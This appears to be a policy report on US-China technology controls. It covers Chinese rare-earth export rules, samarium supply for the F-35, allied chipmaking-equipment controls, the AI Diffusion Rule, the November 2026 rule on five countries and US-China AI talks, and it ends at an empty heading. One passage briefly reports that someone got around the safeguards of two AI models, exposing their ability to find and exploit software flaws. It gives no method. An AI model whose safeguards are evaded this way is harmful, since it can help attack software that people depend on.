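Suppose a Japanese company makes a $2,000 actuator, a motor that moves a mechanical part, whose magnet contains dysprosium from China. If the dysprosium is worth at least $2, the company would need MOFCOM's permission to send the actuator to Germany. If the buyer were the German army, MOFCOM would in principle refuse. The notice applies this policy to every foreign military, whereas the December 2024 ban concerns only the American one.

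Notice 61 also covers AI directly. MOFCOM would decide case by case on items for making advanced chips, and on items for AI research with potential military uses. Chip factories use rare earths in "targets", pieces of metal that a machine knocks atoms off to coat a wafer, and in the magnets inside their machines. In theory, then, MOFCOM could have delayed work at TSMC or on an ASML machine.

According to Squire Patton Boggs, the ministry justified the rules by saying that foreign companies had passed Chinese rare earths to military users since April. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* interprets the ownership clause as a direct response to the American affiliates rule. Officials could have added that clause at the last minute, even if they had drafted the rest earlier.

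Enforcement would have been difficult, because manufacturers often don't know where the dysprosium in a motor came from and MOFCOM has few ways to find out. MOFCOM's main sanction is to refuse a company's next licence, which would deter a company that buys magnets every month, but not one with a large stock or another supplier.

### What the truce suspended

After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, MOFCOM suspended Notice 61 and five other notices until 10 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China suspends some rare earths, lithium battery export control measures*, 2025). A day before the suspension ran out, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, now lists 11 January as the date Notice 61 takes effect.

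| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences (August 2023) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Measures against 16 American organisations on the export control list and 11 on the "unreliable entity list" (April 2025) | Suspended until January 2027 |
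| Notice 61 and five related notices (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Export ban on ten American companies (June 2026) | In force |

The truce thus left the older licensing system intact. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the bar on US military users "remained in place" when MOFCOM extended the suspension of the gallium ban in late November. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April 2025 rare-earth licensing requirements, which cover the dysprosium and terbium used in missile magnets, also remained.

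Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, but this arrangement changed little. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although a new Board of Trade began work that week. Rare earths were still unresolved after Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two governments had replaced a one-year truce with a two-month one. If neither acts by 10 January, both sides' suspended rules will return automatically.

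### From samarium ore to a fighter jet

China has required export licences for samarium and six other rare earths since April 2025. Samarium is alloyed with cobalt to make magnets that keep their strength at temperatures that would ruin the more common neodymium magnets, so engineers use them in jet engines and guided missiles. The New York Times reported in 2025 that each F-35 fighter contains about 50 pounds (23 kilograms) of samarium magnets. The Defense Department's figure of about 920 pounds per F-35 is for all rare-earth materials.

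Much of the world's samarium starts as ore at Bayan Obo, a mine in Inner Mongolia. Workers crush the ore, separate out the rare-earth minerals and dissolve them in acid. Samarium is chemically almost identical to its neighbours in the periodic table, so a refinery has to pass the solution through hundreds of tanks, each separating the elements slightly more. Other plants turn the resulting oxide into metal, melt it with cobalt, grind the alloy to powder and press the powder in a magnetic field to align the grains. They then bake it into a solid block, which a contractor machines to fit a pump or actuator.

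China has a larger share of rare-earth refining and magnet manufacturing than of mining. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), China mined 270,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, compared with 51,000 in the United States and 29,000 in Australia. The International Energy Agency estimates that, for the rare earths used in magnets, China did about 60% of the mining in 2024, 91% of the refining and 94% of the manufacturing of the main type of magnet. Practically all of the world's refined samarium came from China in 2025.

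MOFCOM's April 2025 export licensing rules cover samarium oxide, samarium metal, its alloys and finished samarium-cobalt magnets, so an American magnet maker cannot avoid them by buying the material at an earlier stage. American ore contains some samarium, but the magnet maker could use it only if someone built a plant to separate it.

### Prices, delays and replacements

Samarium oxide cost an average of $2.82 a kilogram in 2025 (USGS, 2026). Samarium makes up roughly a quarter to a third of such a magnet by weight, so the magnets in an F-35 need about $20 worth of oxide. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a trader had been offered samarium at 60 times the standard price. Even at that price, the oxide for one aircraft would cost little more than $1,000, while the jet itself costs over $80 million. The Pentagon can afford almost any price for samarium, so the danger is that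 it won't be able to buy any.

The low price is also why nobody else makes samarium. A refinery that sold 500 tonnes a year at the average 2025 price would earn $1.4 million, far too little to pay for the plant. A Western government that wants samarium therefore has to subsidise production or guarantee a higher price.

The known effects on weapons production are modest. The Wall Street Journal described an American maker of drone parts that delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China. No contractor has publicly reported halting a major weapons programme for lack of Chinese material, though contractors have little reason to disclose such a problem. In the best-known interruption, American law led the Pentagon to stop accepting F-35s for about a month in September 2022 because a pump contained a magnet made with Chinese alloy. The Pentagon then issued a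 waiver. The law restricts where suppliers may melt and produce the magnets, and from 1 January 2027 it will also cover mining and refining. Contractors will then need either samarium mined and processed entirely outside China or more waivers.

Stockpiling is a cheap defence because the quantities are small. Each F-35 needs 23 kilograms of samarium magnets, so a year's production of about 156 aircraft needs only 3.6 tonnes. Congress gave the Pentagon $2 billion in 2025 to enlarge its mineral stockpile, and the stockpile's managers have included samarium-cobalt alloy in their purchase plans. A reserve of alloy would keep assembly lines running for as long as American magnet makers could process it, but it would not support a large wartime increase in output for long.

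New sources take much longer to develop. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported that rebuilding an American rare-earth supply chain could take up to 15 years. According to USGS (2026), the United States still imports all its heavy rare-earth compounds and metals, which include dysprosium and terbium. For rare-earth compounds and metals such as neodymium and samarium, import reliance fell from more than 90% of consumption in 2023 to 53% in 2024, then rose to 67% in 2025.

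The Pentagon made its largest commitment in July 2025, agreeing to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main ingredient of ordinary rare-earth magnets, compared with an average market price of $69 that year. The guarantee protects MP if Chinese producers cut their prices to drive it out of business, a risk that had deterred private investors. MP planned to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. Gallium should be easier to replace because it is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so companies can add equipment to existing plants. USGS lists new gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

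### Listing American defence companies

China also restricts companies by name. In June 2026 MOFCOM banned dual-use exports to ten American companies, including Oshkosh Defense, MP Materials, USA Rare Earth and the drone makers Red Cat and Teal. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) presents the ban as a response to the Pentagon's decision that month to add Alibaba, BYD and other companies to its list of Chinese military companies. On the same day as the export ban, the Finance Ministry barred government buyers from buying products made by 46 American companies, including Lockheed Martin. This was largely symbolic, as Lockheed's military business sells nothing to the Chinese government.

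The ban on MP Materials and USA Rare Earth could matter more, because both are trying to build a supply chain that would let the Pentagon do without Chinese licences. China leads in rare-earth processing equipment as well as materials, so the ban may slow the two companies down. It also strengthens their case for American subsidies.

Suspending a listing may not help a defence company much. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) explains that exporters must still apply for a licence to supply the 16 organisations that MOFCOM listed in April 2025. If any of them is a military user, the December 2024 ban still applies. The US truce with China doesn't protect US allies either. In February 2026 MOFCOM placed 20 Japanese organisations, including Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify who was using China's dual-use exports.

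### Nexperia

The Nexperia dispute showed that even simple chips can become a chokepoint. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes cheap components, such as diodes and transistors, for most of the world's carmakers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the US Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took the power to block the company's major decisions, saying it feared that technology and production would be moved to China. Dutch court documents show that American officials had warned in June that Nexperia might have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid the restrictions. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure.

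On 4 October MOFCOM stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Honda halted production at a Mexican factory later that month. In November, after the Trump-Xi meeting, China exempted shipments for civilian use and the Dutch government suspended its order. By then Nexperia's European managers had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, so the two governments could not restore the supply chain just by withdrawing their measures.

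### AI technology and specialists

China has restricted exports of some AI technology since August 2020, when it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its controlled list, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, to see whether the deal broke rules on technology exports. The Financial Times reported in March that Chinese authorities had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China.

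Other travel restrictions have been informal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Yet Chinese developers such as Moonshot still publish their models for anyone to download. Beijing seems more concerned about losing people and companies than about foreigners using Chinese models.

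### Restraint or a reason to strike first

Mutual chokepoints should deter both governments from restricting exports if each expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh what it would gain. They could instead encourage a government to impose restrictions first if this would stop the other from retaliating, or if it expected to lose its advantage soon. Acting first cannot stop retaliation here. When China withholds samarium, the United States can still withhold chips, and Chinese factories are no better able to replace them than before.

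The fear of losing an advantage is more realistic, because each side is investing heavily to escape the other's chokepoint. China has more reason to worry. Western companies already know how to refine rare earths and make magnets, and mainly lack money and guaranteed customers, while money alone may not get China the most advanced lithography machines quickly. Each use of the mineral controls also shortens the time they will remain effective, as the Pentagon's deal with MP Materials shows. A Chinese official could take this as a reason to act now or to save the controls for a real emergency.

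In 2025, the United States and China both escalated despite their mutual vulnerability. American officials had seen from the April rare-earth licences how much damage China could do, but Washington still issued the affiliates rule in September. China followed with its October controls, and Trump then threatened to restrict exports of "critical software". American officials may have thought the affiliates rule too technical to provoke a serious response. If so, they misjudged China's limits and triggered the retaliation by accident.

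Both sides agreed, only three weeks after China announced its October controls, to suspend the autumn's measures. The parts of Notice 61 covering foreign-made goods were not due to take effect until 1 December, so Beijing had left time to negotiate. The delay is also evidence that the controls were not an economic first strike, because a government trying to do as much damage as possible would not have given its opponent seven weeks to stock up.

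Both governments were more careful in 2026. Beijing answered the Pentagon's list in June with a list of its own, but took no action on the wider supply of rare earths. When BIS restricted remote access to chips in November, MOFCOM said that the rule broke the two leaders' agreement and threatened countermeasures, according to *中國延長對美出口關鍵礦產禁令暫停期* (信報財經新聞 [Hong Kong Economic Journal], 2026). But a week later MOFCOM extended the suspension of its gallium ban.

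This fits the view that 2025 made both sides cautious, but also the simpler explanation that Trump and Xi wanted to protect three summits and would have avoided a crisis even without the chokepoints. Restraint has been limited to civilian trade. China kept its ban on supplying the US military through every round of the truce, and the United States kept most of its chip controls. Each government has evidently decided that it can tolerate the other's restrictions on military supplies, at least while stockpiles, smuggling and substitutes keep the damage small.

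## Allied governments and shared export controls

The United States can stop American companies from selling to China, but China can often buy something similar from another country. If BIS blocks the sale of an American deposition tool and a Japanese company offers one nearly as good, the Chinese fab can buy the Japanese tool after a delay of a few months, and the American company loses a customer. A ban by one country works well only if no other country makes a substitute. The closest example is EUV machines, which are made in the Netherlands.

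The foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict some foreign goods without other governments' agreement, but American officials then have to police companies in other countries. So successive administrations have also tried to persuade allies to write matching rules.

### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, operated without a treaty and eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. The members agreed on a list of embargoed goods. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and any member could block the sale.

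The members often disagreed, even though each had a veto and they shared an enemy. During the Korean War they restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 over American objections, and most of the others followed. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to block a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by extending American controls to foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American designs. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the measure within five months.

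The system also relied on each government to enforce the rules at home. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. Toshiba Machine had described them as simpler models in its licence application. American officials said the Soviet navy used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

COCOM, whose members could veto each other's exports, closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Each government decides for itself whether to license a sale, but additions to the shared control list need consensus, so any member can block one. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have had little hope of adding much that Russia opposes.

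### The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

The Wassenaar list already covered EUV machines, so the Dutch government needed no new law to keep ASML from shipping one to China in 2019. The older immersion machines fell just outside the list. Regulators estimate the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print with a formula:

smallest feature = wavelength × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives a smallest feature size of about 50 nanometres, above the Wassenaar limit of 45. SMIC produces finer patterns than the formula predicts by using repeated exposures.

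In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement on chipmaking equipment but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for newer immersion lithography machines and some deposition tools in September. Neither government named China in its rules. By the time these rules took effect, American toolmakers had been under restrictions for nine to eleven months, while their main foreign competitors could keep selling to China.

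The Dutch rule depended on overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places one layer of a chip on top of another. Machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better needed a licence. Two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, did not, although fabs can use them to make fairly advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over shipments of those models to advanced Chinese fabs because they contain some American parts. The Dutch government extended its own licensing to them in September 2024, so ASML now applied to the Dutch government instead of BIS. This gave the United States the restriction it wanted while returning control of the exports to the Dutch.

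American officials also wanted allies to stop servicing machines that China already owned. A ban on maintenance would gradually have reduced production at fabs that had bought their equipment legally. The Dutch government instead decided on parts and servicing case by case.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and said it was acting "in concert with our allies and partners". It exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its new foreign direct product rules, in effect rewarding them for having controls of their own. It did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan.

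Cooperating on export controls cost the Netherlands fairly little, judging by ASML's accounts. The company's sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, or from 14% of its revenue to 36%. ASML could not sell its best machines there, but Chinese fabs bought far more of the older ones, partly to stock up before the rules became stricter. In early 2024 the company expected the restrictions to affect 10% to 15% of its Chinese sales, or roughly €0.7 billion to €1.1 billion a year based on 2023 sales. The cost was low largely because the Dutch controls left so much trade alone, which also let Chinese fabs buy a great deal of useful equipment.

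| Government | What it agreed to | What it refused or kept | What its companies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No EUV machines for China; licences for newer immersion machines from 2023 and older ones from 2024 | A total ban on immersion sales; control of its own servicing decisions | Sales of ASML's best machines |
| Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment from 2023 | Rules aimed at China by name | Some sales to advanced Chinese fabs |
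| South Korea | Compliance with American rules on memory and equipment | National equipment controls on the Dutch or Japanese scale | Sales of high-bandwidth memory to China; open-ended US permission to equip Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories |

South Korea's losses came mostly from American decisions. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their ordinary memory chips in China, and BIS had let them send American equipment to those factories indefinitely. At the end of 2025, BIS replaced that permission with one-year approvals.

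Like-minded governments have also worked around the Wassenaar deadlock through their national control lists. From 2023 Spain, France, Britain, Canada and others added similar items to these lists, including quantum computers and some advanced chip technology. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception for exports of such items to countries with equivalent controls, and in 2025 the European Union added many of them to its common list. These measures give the participants much of what an updated Wassenaar list would have provided, but no committee supervises them, and a government can drop an item or license it freely whenever its interests change.

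### The AI Diffusion Rule

The equipment controls needed the consent of the two or three governments whose companies made the machines. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered nearly every country that buys AI chips and divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could buy practically none. All other countries could import only a limited amount of computing power without special approval.

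The limit for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That is an eighth of the number of chips OpenAI planned for a single data centre. A government could double its limit by agreeing to align its export controls with Washington's. Large cloud companies from the United States or the 18 allies could exceed the national limit if they kept at least three-quarters of their computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. A middle-tier country that wanted a lot of AI computing would therefore have had to get much of it from a foreign company, most likely an American one.

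The rule also placed the parameters, or "weights", of the most advanced closed AI models under export control for the first time. This control applied to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

The rule placed Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel in the middle tier. It split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 below it. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a company could use the main exception for allies only if it was both located and headquartered in listed countries. A Polish company could not use the exception for a data centre in Germany, nor could a German company use it for one in Poland, although the two countries share a single market. The European Commission objected on the day the rule was published, arguing that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

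The rule responded to a real problem. Chinese companies were renting chips in third countries, and smugglers were shipping chips through the same countries. But a worldwide quota was a very broad measure, and Poland had given Washington no obvious reason to treat it differently from Germany.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. As Morrison Foerster notes, BIS promised a replacement without deciding what it would contain, and companies spent the next year and a half unsure which parts still applied. In November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights and the quotas that allies had complained about. It kept a licence exception for chips still being manufactured, along with the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims the right to regulate advanced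 chips made anywhere.

### Five countries respond to the November 2026 rule

Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil had three days' notice of the licence requirement in the same November rule, which left little time for negotiation. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for treating the five countries as diversion risks.

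South-east Asian governments had attracted data centres partly by staying on good terms with both the United States and China. In *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, Wen (2026) describes the region as a place where American computing power could meet Chinese demand. The licence requirement makes that position harder to keep, but none of the governments openly defied it.

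Singapore responded most carefully. Two of its ministries said they did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws, and that they were discussing "trusted access" for Singaporean companies with American officials (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Thailand's vice minister for commerce was "prepared" for the rule and promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. Earlier in the year, during an inquiry requested by the FBI, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there and found server racks without their AI chips.

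Malaysia has more at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A property consultant in Johor, the country's main data centre hub, said that projects dependent on Chinese customers might struggle to raise money. An anonymous former project manager in Shanghai thought that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-east Asia might never appear. Although this is one person's guess, lenders may act on similar ones.

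Four days before BIS announced the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). After the announcement, Johari told operators to comply but said Malaysia had received no evidence that their tenants had re-exported chips illegally, adding, "We cannot simply accuse" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). When BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's investment agency told data centres not to host or serve them.

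The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December he would accept an American condition that US companies send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept any condition that kept Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. These terms are part of wider trade negotiations and differ from the BIS rule, which covers chips entering Malaysia. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of the year, with about RM60 billion, compared with RM38 billion from China.

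Brazil's government said it was assessing the rule's impact (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warns that the rule could affect a planned government supercomputer and private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through its Redata scheme. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) identifies a project at the port of Pecém in Ceará state as the most likely reason for listing Brazil. Souza's opinion column *Data center no Brasil* also points to the data centre that ByteDance is building in Ceará. If they are right, BIS restricted a whole country largely because of one Chinese customer, even though the rule's limit on remote access already covers that customer.

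The exemption for American-owned companies means that Google, which has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, can import chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor. Washington has a security argument for this, because it can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But the exemption also moves business towards American cloud companies, much as the Diffusion Rule would have done, and Malaysian officials can reasonably wonder whether security or commercial advantage matters more to Washington.

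### Losing access to American models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict AI models themselves, and allies lost access along with everyone else. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that on 12 June the department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even one working in the United States. Reports suggest that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, exposing their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

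Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards.

The order was a practical shock, and it also broke with past legal practice, because American officials had not generally treated the use of software over a network as an export. It did not depend on the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so the removal of that control in November does not prevent another such order. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

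Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. The comparison explains why a short interruption can have lasting effects, but copying a leading AI developer is much harder than launching navigation satellites. A satellite system remains useful for many years, while Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power.

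They therefore recommend that smaller countries combine several partial remedies, including negotiated guarantees of access, domestic data centres that can run models, shared regional computing and freely downloadable models. Some of these still depend on the United States or China. A French data centre would probably need American chips, and many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so Beijing could restrict future versions.

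The June order is better evidence that American policy is unpredictable than that the US intends to coerce its allies. It cut off American users too, and the department loosened it within weeks. But the reason matters little to a hospital or cyber defence agency that relies on such a model and loses access to it.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the State Department launched a more cooperative project called Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom signed at the start, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign there.

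Pax Silica is a non-binding arrangement for members to invest together and protect sensitive technology. It has no shared control list and gives no member a say over another's exports, so as an export control body it is weaker than Wassenaar, let alone COCOM. It appeals to allies because a joint mine or chip factory gives them a commercial reason to stay, whereas export controls on their own mostly require them to give up sales. Pax Silica also addresses China's hold over rare earths, which threatens most of the members.

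Membership has not protected governments from American controls. Eleven months after Singapore signed, BIS listed it as a diversion risk.

### Common task or imposed cost?

Supporters of joint controls argue that they strengthen an alliance by giving its members a shared task. Officials who work out a common list have to exchange intelligence, compare licences and agree on which technologies are dangerous. The Netherlands and Japan have kept their equipment controls through changes of government, and the parallel national lists grew even though no treaty required them. These governments were already worried about China, however, so the controls may have deepened their cooperation but did not create it. Japan in particular has its own disputes with Beijing and would probably have moved closer to Washington anyway.

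Critics reply that Washington decides on the controls and other countries bear the cost. American policy towards Nvidia has helped their case. The United States took a 25% share of H200 sales to China while still expecting ASML not to sell its best machines there. Allies may accept losses for common security, but they have less reason to do so when Washington is profiting from an exception.

The two readings fit different countries. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that the United States cannot replace, so American officials had to negotiate with them, and both kept their own licensing systems. Poland and Singapore mainly buy chips, and Washington consulted them much less when it wrote the rules. Poland was not in the top tier in 2025, despite being a NATO member. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts this difference, because a government with a hub on its territory can bargain over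 how others use that hub.

Buyers could still weaken the controls by turning to Chinese suppliers, but few Chinese AI chips are available to them at present. Huawei is keeping its AI chips in China for now, so a Malaysian operator that lost access to Nvidia would have no comparable source. Anwar told Malaysia's parliament that the country had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip industry. His government may change its position once Chinese factories have chips to spare.

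## US-China government talks on AI

While the United States was pressing its allies to restrict China's access to chips, it was also trying to talk to China about the dangers of AI. Critics of the controls say they undermine these talks, because Beijing has little reason to discuss safety with a government that is trying to slow it down. But contact did not consistently fall after new restrictions or pick up when Washington relaxed the rules, as would be expected if controls prevented dialogue.

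| Date | Restrictions and disputes | Official contact |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | China cancels or suspends eight kinds of talks and cooperation |
| October–November 2022 | First major chip rules (7 October) | Biden and Xi meet in Bali 38 days later |
| October–November 2023 | Tighter chip rules (17 October) | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside, 29 days later, to hold AI talks |
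| May 2024 | Washington revokes some licences to supply Huawei (7 May) | Officials hold AI talks in Geneva a week later |
| July 2024 | US arms sales to Taiwan | China suspends arms-control talks |
| November–December 2024 | Memory and equipment controls (2 December) | Biden and Xi endorse human control over nuclear weapons 16 days earlier |
| 2025 | H20 restricted in April, released in July | Several rounds of trade talks, none on AI |
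| May 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales since January | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| September 2026 | Existing controls stay in force | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule (16 November) | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen three days later |

The United States issued three of its main chip rules, each within six weeks before a meeting of the two presidents, and neither government cancelled any of those meetings. The longest gap in AI talks lasted 28 months, from May 2024 to September 2026, during which the United States tightened its chip controls and then partly loosened them.

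The dates are better evidence of whether talks happen than of what they achieve, because officials plan summits months ahead and a president who resents a new rule can still attend but offer less.

### Breaks over Taiwan

China cancelled three sets of military talks on 5 August 2022, after Pelosi visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The talks included calls between regional commanders and meetings on avoiding accidents at sea. China also suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation, including climate talks. The United States issued its first major chip rules two months later, so they cannot have caused this break. The two militaries resumed regular talks only after the Woodside meeting, which took place a month after the United States tightened those rules.

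In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, which the two governments had revived the previous November. Its foreign ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing had never been keen to discuss limits on an arsenal much smaller than America's, so the sales may have been a convenient reason to stop. Even so, Beijing cited Taiwan in both cases, and it announced no comparable suspension over a chip rule.

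Other events have interrupted contact too. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 because a Chinese surveillance balloon had drifted across the United States. The war with Iran delayed Trump's 2026 visit to Beijing, according to Bloomberg's *China Confirms Trump-Xi Summit to Proceed This Week After Delay* (2026).

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. By China's account, Xi also complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were seriously harming Chinese interests. The presidents did not pledge that day to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, although press reports had predicted that they would.

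The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a National Security Council official who had helped design the chip controls, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science, industry and internet agencies. Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they would not negotiate over US technology restrictions.

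The two governments published separate accounts. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions and pressure in AI, and it called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. The White House described the talks as candid and constructive and said the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips, among other goods. The governments later spoke of a second round but had not held one when Biden left office in January 2025.

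At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' written accounts. This remains the most specific commitment on military AI that the two countries have made in writing.

The statement required neither side to give up much. The Pentagon had promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human involved in such decisions, and no government is known to want a machine to make them. The statement also allows either military to use AI to detect incoming missiles, judge whether a warning is real or recommend a response. An officer with ten minutes to act on a machine's warning would formally be in control but might have no way to check it. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance.

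Still, this was the first such statement Beijing had joined with Washington, and it came four months after China suspended the arms-control talks. The United States imposed the controls on high-bandwidth memory sixteen days after the statement. China retaliated with its gallium ban but did not withdraw from the nuclear statement.

### From trade talks to an AI dialogue

The Trump administration held at least five rounds of trade talks with China in 2025, in which chip licences and rare earths were major subjects. Both governments had opportunities to raise AI safety, so the chip controls are a poor explanation for why they held no separate AI dialogue that year. A more likely explanation is that the new administration cared more about winning the AI race than about negotiating safeguards.

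AI returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit of May 2026. According to a Fudan University commentary (2026), the meeting moved AI issues into a more practical framework for talks. The presidents also adopted the goal of a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability means that no major power has a strong incentive to attack first or enter an arms race. The Chinese phrase also covers trade and diplomacy.

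News of a planned AI dialogue came out in July. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators saw it as a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race, but still expected more American restrictions.

The first session took place in New York, the weekend before the September summit in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles trade, and their teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue, although the two governments had also held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024.

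Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump showed less interest in public, posting before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

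### Two texts from September 2026

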